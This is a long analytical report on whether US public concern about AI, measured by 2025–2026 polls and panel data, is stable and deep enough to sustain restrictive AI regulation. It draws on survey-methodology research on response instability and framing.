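# Whether public concern about AI is stable enough to sustain restrictive regulation

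## What people say about AI, and what "stable enough" would mean

In surveys from late 2026, most Americans say they are worried about artificial intelligence (AI) and favour more government regulation of it. Far fewer name AI among the issues they most want politicians to deal with. It is therefore unclear whether public support is strong enough to pass a law that the AI industry dislikes, despite a well-funded campaign against it, and then to keep that law in force through years of enforcement, when somebody has to bear the cost.

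Here, "concern" means a survey answer that AI is worrying, harmful or moving too fast. "Restrictive regulation" means binding rules that stop, delay or set conditions on the building or use of AI. People can be concerned without wanting any particular law, but poll coverage often treats concern as support for one.

### Opinion in late 2026

One of the better recent samples comes from the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press news agency and the research organisation NORC. The Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection rather than from volunteers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats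 and 54% among Republicans.

Earlier that month Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported another poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. The difference does not show that public alarm surged, because one poll covered adults and the other voters, and wording alone can move a result by several points. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey literature for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn that findings depend heavily on question framing, sampling method and timing.

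Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed registered voters over six days ending on 5 October. According to a Taiwanese summary of the results, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. About 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. Among Democrats, 80% supported stricter regulation, as did 61% of Republicans.

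Other polls on regulation find majorities of a similar size. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Among frequent AI users, 62% wanted more. University of Southern California researchers found a higher share with a differently worded question. Of the 2,980 Americans they surveyed in October, 76% said that government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

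A 2025 survey across all fifty states produced a much lower figure. The Civic Health and Institutions Project asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, and let people answer that they were not sure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical digest on the field, reports that 41% chose "not far enough", 27% chose "too far", and roughly a third were not sure. The comparison is imperfect, since respondents had to predict what the federal government would do and the survey is a year older. Still, the large share who were not sure suggests that some of the 66% and the 76% may be non-attitudes, meaning answers that people produce on the spot when they had no opinion before being asked.

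Opinion outside the United States is more positive about AI and harder to summarize. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. According to Stanford HAI, 52% said AI products made them nervous and 59% said the products had more benefits than drawbacks, so at least one person in ten said both. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, ranging from 81% in Singapore to 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. In a separate poll by Ipsos and Google, 58% thought it more important to advance science and medicine through AI, while 41% chose protecting affected industries through regulation. That result is limited evidence because protecting industries is different from making AI safe, but it is a reason not to assume that American opinion represents the world's. British opinion looks closer to American opinion. *Extinction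 risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes polling in which 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers.

### From worry to action

Worrying about AI is different from wanting "more regulation." It is easy to want more regulation, because the phrase doesn't specify a rule, its drawbacks or who would lose out. Supporting a specific restriction is harder, and acting on that view, by switching a vote or attending a council meeting, is harder still. Dreksler and colleagues argue more generally that what someone thinks about a subject differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do.

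Different kinds of restrictions also stop different things and please different people. Several figures below come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which works to persuade policymakers that AI needs oversight.

- Bans and pauses forbid a kind of system or use, either for good or until developers meet some condition. In the June survey 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it.
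- Licences and pre-release reviews oblige a developer to get past an official before putting a system on the market. A formal review process before release had 65% support.
- Mandatory safety standards let anyone build, provided the product meets set requirements. Compulsory safety testing before release had 71% support, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes a "vast majority" in favour of making companies meet independent safety benchmarks.
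- Data centre moratoriums and limits hold back the buildings that house the computers. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, according to 商傳媒, 56% of voters supported limits on construction.

Legal liability is a borderline case. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a study for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, found that about 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children. Liability makes a company pay after the harm occurs, so it doesn't directly delay anything, though large enough payouts might.

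Support for AI regulation drops, and the parties move further apart, as the questions get more specific. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation in general, but only 69% and 43% supported limits on data centres. *AJC poll* (Donastorg, 2026) found a similar pattern in Georgia, where majorities of both parties supported regulating AI but differed more over data centre construction. A cross-party majority for regulation in general therefore doesn't guarantee one for the specific rule in a bill.

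There is less evidence about whether people would act on their concern. In October, Navigator Research found that 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, a third of the share who want more regulation. (Political scientists use "salience" to mean how important people consider an issue compared with others, especially when they vote.) Voters who are concerned about AI also have no obvious party to turn to. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% think that neither party can do a good job. Many people told Toscano and Stone that a candidate's position on AI would shift their vote, but Toscano and Stone themselves advise treating such reports with some skepticism.

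### Three tests of stability

An opinion can be stable in one sense and not in another, so it helps to give the senses names.

The aggregate test is whether the national percentage holds over time, and for general demand for regulation it mostly does. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about 1,300 people in February and March 2026, and about as many in June and July, whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" went from 65% to 68% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Opposition to new data centres in people's own area was less stable, rising from 49% to 61% over the same months, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). General feeling about AI has also soured, but more slowly. Axios' *An AI hate wave is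 here* (2026) cites YouGov polling in which negative views rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Supporters of restriction may welcome these increases, but opinion that shifts twelve points in four months has not settled and could also shift back.

The individual test is whether the same people give the same answers when asked again. Researchers call the failure to do so response instability. They measure it with a test–retest correlation, which runs from 0, where a person's first answer does not help predict the second, to 1, where everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else.

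A steady national percentage can hide a complete failure here. Take an invented town of 90 people. In March a pollster asks all of them whether government should regulate AI more, and 60 say yes. In September the pollster goes back to the same 90, and again 60 say yes. The local paper prints "No change". Person by person, though, the answers look like this:

| | Yes in September | No in September | Total |
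|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in March | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| No in March | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 90 |

Forty of the 90 changed sides. In September, two-thirds of those who had said yes in March said yes, and so did two-thirds of those who had said no. Someone's first answer therefore doesn't help predict the second, and the correlation between them is 0. In a neighbouring town, the same 60 people might say yes both times, and the headline result would be identical. Most published trends compare polls of different people, which can't distinguish between these two towns. Repeated interviews with the same people can, but they are scarce on AI.

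The opposition test is whether support survives pressure against it. A party leader may oppose a bill, giving followers an elite cue, a signal about which side to take. An industry group may advertise a rival frame, a way of presenting the issue that gives one reason, such as jobs or competition with China, more weight than others. Support may also fall without a campaign, as people experience the law's costs. A poll taken before these pressures arise is poor evidence of whether support will survive them, even if it shows a large majority.

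How stable public concern needs to be depends on the law. A town that wants to block one data centre needs a local majority only until the planning decision is made. A national licensing system needs support that lasts through drafting, passage, lawsuits and probably a change of government. By then, most voters will have turned to other issues, while the licensed companies will still be focused on the law. The three tests also differ in importance. If individuals change their minds but overall support withstands opposition campaigns, legislators still face a dependable majority. Years of steady polling matter little if support collapses when opponents start spending.

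### Three rival answers

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thinks the concern is real but shallow. In a long May 2026 post, excerpted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Do Americans really hate AI?*, he cited a survey by the political data analyst David Shor in which AI ranked 29th among Americans' most important issues, and argued that "it's a big leap from negative sentiment to meaningful political action". He compared AI to social media, which had faced ten years of disapproval, protests and even a shooting at YouTube's headquarters without, in his view, any meaningful political action. He predicted that a populist backlash will come when unemployment moves by around two percentage points and people blame AI. A month later he told Gilson (2026), in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that a backlash, as he uses the term, requires tangible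 policy action driven by an organised mass effort, and that it had not arrived because AI had not yet meaningfully affected jobs.

Daron Shaw, a pollster who works on the Fox News surveys, reaches a similar view to Hall's for a different reason. He says in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) that opposing data centres is a short-term win for politicians, but that attitudes to AI regulation "remain fluid". Hall's argument doesn't depend on attitudes being fluid, because people can hold the same opinion for a decade without ever voting on it. But Hall's evidence on priorities quickly became dated. Navigator Research found that the share of people placing AI in their top five tripled from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026.

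Others see a settled cross-party majority. The AI Policy Institute holds that "the same majority prefers binding oversight to the alternatives" across party, age, gender and question wording. Its strongest result is that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. It also gives a reason to expect the majority to last. Most of its policy questions presented each option with the best objection to it, and respondents still favored oversight. The Institute for Family Studies reports similarly broad opposition to attempts to stop American states from passing their own AI laws. Michael Toscano, a senior fellow there, describes "persistent opposition across multiple surveys, demographic groups, and political affiliations" in National Law Review's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*.

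Both organisations want AI regulated, and the AI Policy Institute has a sister group that lobbies for it, so their choice of questions warrants some caution. Their results are consistent with those of Reuters/Ipsos and the University of Southern California, however. The more serious problem is that the results are limited as evidence of stability. Repeated surveys with similar findings are relevant to the aggregate test. Questions that include an objection are slightly relevant to the opposition test, but one sentence in a two-day online survey is a mild form of opposition. Agreement between Democrats and Republicans would also be stronger evidence if their leaders had already made AI a partisan issue.

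The remaining answer is that organised interests and events decide policy, so average opinion is a poor guide to it. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue roughly this in *Billionaire Backlash*. By Prospect's summary, corporate lobbying usually prevails over public opinion. Corporate scandals are the exception, "one of the few forces capable of upsetting the comfortable capture of government". In their account, a scandal can activate latent opinion, a view that is politically inactive until an event or a campaign triggers it. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) applies the idea to the big technology firms and treats scandals as focusing events, which are sudden and visible harms that draw public and official attention to a problem.

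The organised interests are present. Leading the Future, a political committee that backs pro-AI candidates, started with $140 million, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*. Committees tied to a rival group, Public First, had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). If Culpepper and Lee are right, a steady 66% in a quiet month is a poor guide to what a legislature will do. It would matter more whether a scandal occurs and whether somebody has a bill ready when it does. Public opinion would still matter, because a scandal can only activate a view that people already hold, at least in outline, and polls are the main evidence that they hold one.

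## Whether the same people give the same answer twice

Polls are weak evidence that people hold opinions, because people will answer questions about things they have never heard of. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans about the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had invented. They could call it a good move for the United States, a good thing but a matter for the individual states, all right for foreign countries but unnecessary at home, or worthless. About 70% chose one of the four.

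Textbooks often repeat the story of Gill's study, but when the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked for documentation of it in 1981, they found none and concluded that it was an anecdote. Their own research suggested that made-up opinions are a significant source of error, but less common than Gill's figure implies. A University of Cincinnati study estimated that 20% to 40% of Americans will offer such an opinion.

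Most people have heard of AI, but some may never have thought about regulating it until an interviewer brings it up. One way to find out is to ask the same people again later.

### Converse's coin flippers

Philip Converse, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, could test whether people gave the same answer twice because the university's researchers had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Each time, they had asked the same policy questions, on subjects such as job guarantees, foreign aid and school desegregation. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Correlations between people's answers in different interviews ran from about 0.3 to 0.5 for the policy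 questions, compared with more than 0.7 for party loyalty. He estimated from roll-call votes that members of Congress would have taken the same side about 18 times in 20.

Converse used the third interview to rule out most of the possibility that people had changed their minds. If opinions drift, a person's 1956 answer should predict the 1960 answer less well than the 1958 answer does, because there has been more time to drift. The 1956 answers predicted just as well. Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions and repeated them, while the rest answered more or less at random each time. He later called the random answers non-attitudes.

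This two-group model almost perfectly fitted the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Fewer than one American in five seemed to have a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, and Converse allowed for a small number of people who had genuinely changed sides. People who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on it, almost as steady as party loyalty.

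In the model, the correlation equals the share of the public with firm opinions if the people who answer at random split in the same proportions as the people with firm opinions. A correlation of 0.4 would then mean that 40% had firm opinions and 60% answered at random.

### Vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed inconsistent answers to the questions instead. In his model, voters have real positions, but vague wording and vague answer categories make those positions hard to report. For example, someone who wants AI companies to test their products but doesn't want a new federal agency might be asked whether she wants more regulation. She could say yes in March and no in September without having changed her mind. Achen estimated that this "measurement error" accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency in the older data.

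If he was right, combining several questions on a subject should help, because their errors partly cancel. If half of the variation in answers to one question is noise, averaging five such questions with unrelated errors reduces the noise to about 17% of the variation, and averaging ten reduces it to 9%. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder tried this in 2008 with large sets of American survey questions. They found that opinions on broad subjects, such as government's role in the economy, became steadily more stable as they averaged more questions, and could approach the stability of party loyalty.

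That is good evidence that most people have general political leanings, but weaker evidence that they have opinions about particular bills. A voter might have a durable feeling that somebody should restrain the AI companies and still have no settled view on whether a federal office should license large models. An average of ten questions would pick up that feeling, but public support for a licensing bill would depend on the answer to a single question.

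Achen's account also doesn't explain the noise. Zaller and Feldman complained in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) that "measurement error" often makes up half or more of the variation in answers, and that nobody had said what it consisted of.

### Mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman's explanation was that most people have reasons to favour each side of most issues, which they called "considerations". In their account, people answer an interviewer's question by averaging whichever considerations come to mind, and those they have thought about recently come to mind more easily. Someone who rarely thinks about the subject may come up with only one if the interviewer is moving quickly.

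In 1987, interviewers asked a teacher twice about government spending. In May, the teacher emphatically wanted more of it because the country had an education crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. The answer changed because the question brought a different subject to mind the second time, not because the teacher was ignorant or confused by the wording.

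The teacher took part in a study designed to test the theory. Interviewers asked 457 people in May, and 360 of them again in June, about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. They also asked people to say in their own words what the questions brought to mind. When interviewers made people stop and think before answering, about three-quarters showed some sign of conflict across the two interviews. People whose remarks were evenly balanced gave the same answer in both interviews 50% to 63% of the time, depending on the issue and the version of the survey. For people whose remarks all pointed one way, the range was 73% to 96%. However, people mostly didn't notice the conflict in their own remarks, and conflict within a single interview barely predicted who would switch.

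AI seems to be a subject on which people hold conflicting views. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that American adults saw both risks and benefits in it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in spring, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. In summer, 6% expected a positive effect on privacy and data security and 69% a negative one. Many people must therefore hold both a hope and a fear, and their view of AI in general may depend on which one the last news story was about.

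The theory can also account for steady polls. Suppose that two-thirds of everybody's considerations favour more regulation, and that everybody answers with the first one that occurs to them. Every poll would then find about 67% in favour. Yet each person would give the same answer twice only 56% of the time, and the test–retest correlation would be zero, as in the invented town of the previous section. An opposition campaign in such a country wouldn't have to convert anyone. It would only have to change which reasons people thought of. (Zaller later added an account of how people receive and accept messages from politicians, which belongs with the question of party leaders.)

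*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) rejects both older explanations. Respondents answered identical two-choice questions twice in the same survey, a few minutes apart, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. They had no time to change their minds, and tests suggested that they didn't remember seeing the question before. Improving badly worded questions made no clear difference. Neither did showing people the same attention-directing question before each attempt, which should have made answers more consistent if shifting considerations were the main cause.

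Jenke and King think much of the randomness is ordinary human behaviour. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, and that nothing else was known about the candidates. They then asked people to vote in four such races. Voting for A every time was the sensible choice, but 45% of people did not do so. In a typical version of their model, people pick an option with a probability equal to their confidence in it. Someone who picks one side with probability *p* will give different answers on two occasions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A 23% rate of switching would result if everyone picked their preferred side 87% of the time.

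Their test of considerations is fairly narrow, because it controlled the question that came just before another but not what a teacher, say, had been reading for a month. Many of their questions also asked people to choose between invented candidates or policies, about which nobody has a prior opinion. But 23% is a useful baseline for how often people switch answers when no time has passed. Given that baseline, switching over several months isn't by itself a sign that people lack real opinions.

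### Separating noise from change

Survey researchers put the problem in one line:

observed correlation = reliability × true stability

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. True stability is the correlation between people's real opinions at the two interviews. The equation assumes that the question is equally reliable in both interviews and that the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other.

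Interviewing the same people twice gives one correlation, which depends on both how noisy the question is and how much people changed their minds. A correlation of 0.55 could come from a noisy question on which nobody changed their mind, or from a perfectly reliable question on which many people did. Two interviews are not enough to tell these cases apart, however carefully they are conducted and however many people take part.

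A third interview makes it possible to separate real changes of opinion from unreliable answers, using a method the sociologist David Heise set out in 1969. If opinions drift step by step, their true stability from the first interview to the third equals the stability from the first to the second multiplied by the stability from the second to the third. The reliability of the question is then the correlation between interviews one and two multiplied by the correlation between two and three, divided by the correlation between one and three.

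Suppose that each interview correlates at 0.55 with the next. If the first and third interviews also correlate at 0.55, reliability is 0.55 × 0.55 ÷ 0.55, which is 0.55. True stability is 1, so all of the switching was noise. If the first and third correlate at only 0.43, reliability is about 0.70 and true stability is about 0.78 per step, so some of the switching was real change.

Converse's data looked like the all-noise case. Zaller and Feldman cite later studies of three- and five-wave panels that reached much the same conclusion, that almost all response instability is random. But researchers can't tell from three interviews where the noise comes from. Converse could read the same correlations as evidence that the public lacked opinions, and Achen as evidence that the survey questions were bad.

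### The Annenberg panel

The best available evidence for AI comes from a panel interviewed twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's February–March and June–July surveys, which appeared earlier as two separate polls, mostly involved the same people. Of the 1,330 adults in the first survey, 1,241 (93%) also took part in the second.

The Center published test–retest correlations for four questions. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country over ten years and 0.55 for support for or opposition to new data centres nearby. For two questions closer to matters of fact, it was 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month and 0.56 for how much they had heard about it. People's forecasts of what AI would do to the United States were therefore about as consistent as their reports of their own recent behaviour, although that behaviour can actually change in four months.

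Nobody has published the reliability of these questions, so true stability depends on an assumption:

| Question | Observed correlation | True stability if reliability is 0.7 | True stability if reliability is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's expected impact on the US | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| New data centres in the area | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

For a given observed correlation, a more reliable question implies less stable opinions, because noise explains less of the switching. On the equation's assumptions, reliability can't be lower than the observed correlation, since true stability can't exceed 1. Both questions must therefore be less noisy than the typical one that Zaller and Feldman described, in which noise made up at least half the variation. One reason may be that both questions offered five answer options. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated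 the reliability of 96 attitude questions from three-wave panels and found that questions with more answer options tended to be more reliable.

The choice between 0.7 and 0.8 matters a great deal over the life of a law. If opinions on AI's impact kept drifting at the same pace, true stability over a year would be about 0.76 on the lower assumption and 0.51 on the higher one. But they may well not keep drifting, since Converse found no such decay over four years, and drift on a new subject could slow as people make up their minds. Two interviews are not enough to tell.

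The figure of 0.64 also somewhat overstates how consistent the public's answers are, because it covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 panel members. The remaining 12% presumably answered "not sure" at least once, and they are the people most likely to lack an opinion.

Converse's correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 are not a close match for the AI figures, because they covered two years instead of four months and he used a rank correlation that usually gives lower numbers. Zaller and Feldman provide a closer match, from a panel that answered the same questions in January and June 1980. Depending on the issue, 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer both times, when about 30% would have done so by chance. Their tables for two questions are detailed enough to calculate correlations, which are about 0.42 for relations with Russia and 0.47 for the level of government services, excluding people who were unsure.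 The tables combine seven-point scales into three categories, which lowers the correlations a little. Even allowing for that, opinion on AI in 2026 looks at least as stable as opinion on the Cold War and the welfare state did in 1980. Opinion on those two subjects was not very stable, but governments still made lasting policy on both.

### Regulation and data centres

The survey question most relevant to restrictive regulation is whether government has done enough to regulate AI. The Center published no test–retest correlation for this question, only the average change among people it interviewed twice. The share answering "too little" rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to +7.1), so there may have been no change. Navigator Research also found a rising trend, but it didn't compare the same people over time.

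As in the invented town, a small average change can hide a lot of switching. The width of the interval gives a rough idea of how much there was. If nobody had switched, the average change would be exactly zero with no uncertainty, and the more people switch, the wider the interval becomes. The survey's design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance of its estimates, was 1.67. Working backwards from these numbers, about 27% of the panel moved into or out of the "too little" camp between spring and summer. The same calculation for opposition to local data centres gives a similar total, 26%, but a very different pattern:

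| Answer | Moved towards it | Moved away from it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | about 15% | about 12% | +3.4 points |
| Opposes new data centres in the area | about 19% | about 7% | +12.5 points |

These estimates assume that weighting affects changes in people's answers as much as it affects the answers themselves. The share who changed their answer on regulation could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a third.

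On these figures, about 82% of the people who said "too little" in spring also said it in summer, compared with about 43% of everyone else. The implied correlation is around 0.4, compared with 0 in the invented town. It is lower than for the other questions, partly because it comes from answers reduced to yes or no, and two categories hold less information than five.

The same 0.4 has very different implications under the competing theories. In Converse's model, about 40% of adults have a firm opinion on whether government has done enough. If two-thirds of them say "too little", firm supporters of more action are only 26% of the public. In a simple version of Achen's model, everyone has a real opinion, 74% really think government has done too little, and people misreport their view about one time in six. Both models produce a headline figure of 66% saying "too little" and the same amount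 of switching between answers.

The evidence leans towards Achen's version, though not decisively. In the summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little". If six in ten Democrats were answering at random and splitting two to one for "too little", all the rest would have to say "too little" to bring the total to 80%. The overall rate of switching is also close to the 23% that Jenke and King found when only minutes had passed, which suggests that most of it is noise around real leanings. If so, a legislator could rely on the majority still being there in a few months, even though any particular constituent might have changed their answer.

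Random answering can't easily explain the 12.5-point shift in opinion on data centres, however, because people who answer at random switch in both directions and their changes mostly cancel out. The interval for the shift is 9.0 to 16.1 points, and support fell by 7.1 points among the same people. Real change doesn't necessarily lower the correlation. If everyone had moved one step towards opposition, the correlation would have been 1, because everyone's relative position would have stayed the same. The correlation of 0.55 reflects some mixture of noise and some people moving while others stayed put.

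Nearly all of the movement was into strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44% while mild opposition slipped from 18% to 16%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes protests in dozens of states at the time, and pauses on permits for large data centres in New York and Texas. How much people used AI in the spring didn't predict whether they would oppose a data centre later. In summer, opposition was 64% among people who hadn't used AI in the past month and 60% among the heaviest users.

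Other pollsters found the same trend. In January, when POLITICO and the polling firm Public First asked people about a data centre within three miles of their homes, 37% were in favour and 28% against. By July, 24% were in favour and 41% against, according to BTW Media. The share on neither side was 35% both times, so the net shift was from support to opposition. Over a longer period, Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that voters supported building data centres in their area by 51% to 26% in March 2025, but opposed them by 52% to 36% that December and by 65% to about 25% in April 2026. A Heatmap Pro poll in August 2026, reported in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), found 75% of registered voters opposed. Strong support had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year.

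Levels of opposition to AI data centers differ a lot from poll to poll, partly because of wording. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports that Gallup found seven in ten Americans opposed in early March, when Annenberg, which let people say "neither", found 49%. But opposition moves in the same direction in each series, and wording can't easily explain that because each series kept its wording the same.

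The polls differ more on which party's opposition rose faster. In the POLITICO polls, opposition rose from 33% to 53% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, but only from 26% to 33% among Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). Annenberg found a slightly bigger rise among Republicans, from 39% to 54%, than among Democrats, from 57% to 69%. Subgroup figures are noisy, so it would be unwise to decide from these whether the issue is becoming partisan.

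At the start of the year, many people seem to have been forming their opinions on data centres as they answered. In February, Bordelon and Miller (2026) wrote in *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* that national opinion looked "up for grabs". E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that, in the same POLITICO polling, many people admitted to knowing little about the facilities, and their views shifted noticeably with the details they heard. Zaller and Feldman's theory implies that answers should become steadier on "doorstep" issues, which people think about in everyday life. If they are right, opinion on data centres should be more stable in the next round of interviews than it was in this one. Between surveys, a site proposed a few miles away gives people a reason to think about data centres, but they mostly have no such reason to think about a federal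 licensing scheme for AI models.

### Answering without knowing much

In Annenberg's summer survey, 19% of respondents had heard, read or seen only a little about AI, and another 5% had heard nothing. Yet only 1% gave no opinion on whether the government had done enough to regulate it. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 47% had heard little or nothing about it, but only 2% gave no opinion on regulation. This somewhat resembles people's willingness to give pollsters opinions on the Metallic Metals Act, a fictitious law.

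People were much readier to admit uncertainty on other questions:

| Question | Not sure |
|---|---|
| Has government done too little, too much or the right amount to regulate AI? (summer) | 1% |
| Will AI's impact on the country be positive or negative? (summer) | 8% |
| How will AI affect household utility costs? (spring) | 26% |
| How will AI affect US competition with China? (spring) | 30% |
| Should the federal government or the states lead on regulating AI? (spring) | 33% |

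The "not sure" figures include refusals, and some of the differences between them probably come from how openly each question invited that answer. Even so, almost everyone will say whether there has been enough regulation, while a third won't say which level of government should take charge of it. That is a basic choice in any bill, and Congress and the states are already fighting over it.

People can have a real opinion about regulating AI without knowing the details. Someone who distrusts large companies, for example, may give the same answer every time without having read anything about the subject. The greater worry is that people without a view may say there is "too little" regulation because that seems the natural answer for any new technology. Their answers would then be consistent but wouldn't mean much. Random errors cancel out in a large poll, but a shared habit of answering one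 way doesn't, and it would inflate the majority in every survey that used the question. Asking about an invented AI law might reveal this habit, which test–retest correlations can't detect.

A longer panel would at least show how much of the switching is noise. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker* is billed as longitudinal and had completed four waves by the winter of 2025–26. But the university describes it as a nationally representative survey with 1,051 respondents per wave, which doesn't establish that it reinterviews the same people. Annenberg already has a panel, and one more round of interviews with it would be enough for Heise's calculation if Annenberg also published a correlation for the regulation question.

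## How far reframing and counter-arguments move opinion

A panel that gives steady answers from spring to summer shows how firm opinion is when hardly anyone is trying to change it. Opponents of an AI law would try to change it, perhaps by arguing that the law would hand China the lead in AI or that data centres use less water than people think. They would want voters to have that argument in mind when the law came up for a vote.

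A frame can change people's answers without telling them anything new. Dennis Chong and James Druckman, two of the leading researchers on framing, describe an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = (weight₁ × evaluation₁) + (weight₂ × evaluation₂) + …

A person's attitude toward a policy can be modeled as a weighted sum of evaluations. Each evaluation is how good or bad the person thinks the policy is in one respect, and each weight is how much that respect matters to them at the time. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a voter rates a licensing bill at +4 for safety and −4 for American competitiveness. If safety has a weight of 0.7, her attitude is 2.8 − 1.2 = +1.6, and she supports the bill. An advertisement about China then raises the weight of competitiveness from 0.3 to 0.6, which lowers the weight of safety to 0.4. Her attitude falls to 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8, and she opposes the bill, although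 her beliefs about it haven't changed. A message can also change the evaluations, for instance by convincing her that licensing wouldn't make anyone safer, and most real messages change both the weights and the evaluations to some degree.

Early framing experiments usually gave people only one side of an argument. In 2007 Chong and Druckman published experiments in which people read different mixtures of frames about controls on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Strong frames, meaning those people found compelling, influenced opinion more than weak frames that people saw more often, and strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out.

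A 2010 study found that when people heard opposing messages days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the latest because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. People who had thought hard about the first message were more likely to stick with it. The last side to reach voters before a decision therefore has an advantage that it wouldn't have if voters heard both cases together.

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) provides some evidence on which AI frames people find compelling. Voters read statements by public figures without being told who had made them. Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI is working against "the working man" drew 44% agreement, while 35% agreed with the investor and White House adviser David Sacks that America must cut red tape to help its companies win. Only 32% agreed with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that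 developing AI is a moral obligation. The paper's publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes federal limits on state AI laws, and Andreessen's statement is much grander than a competent professional advertisement would be. But only 21% disagreed with Sacks, which leaves 44% who took neither side on the argument that opponents of regulation use most.

### Three speeches by an invented politician

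In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, published in March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested AI frames on 11,418 people: 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. They ran the survey in October and early November 2024.

Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician said automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote these technologies. In the pessimistic one, he predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, he called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether people would sign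 one of three petitions on the website Change.org.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |

Demand for intervention was about 71% after people read the pessimistic statement and about 61% after they read the optimistic one. A majority wanted intervention whatever they had read. The balanced statement combined both cases, and its effect was closer to that of the pessimistic one, which suggests that fear of job losses is the stronger frame.

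The question didn't specify the kind of intervention, though, which could include subsidising AI. When participants chose from a list of specific policies, support for constraints on big technology companies rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one. A speech can apparently make people want political action on AI without making them any clearer about which action they want.

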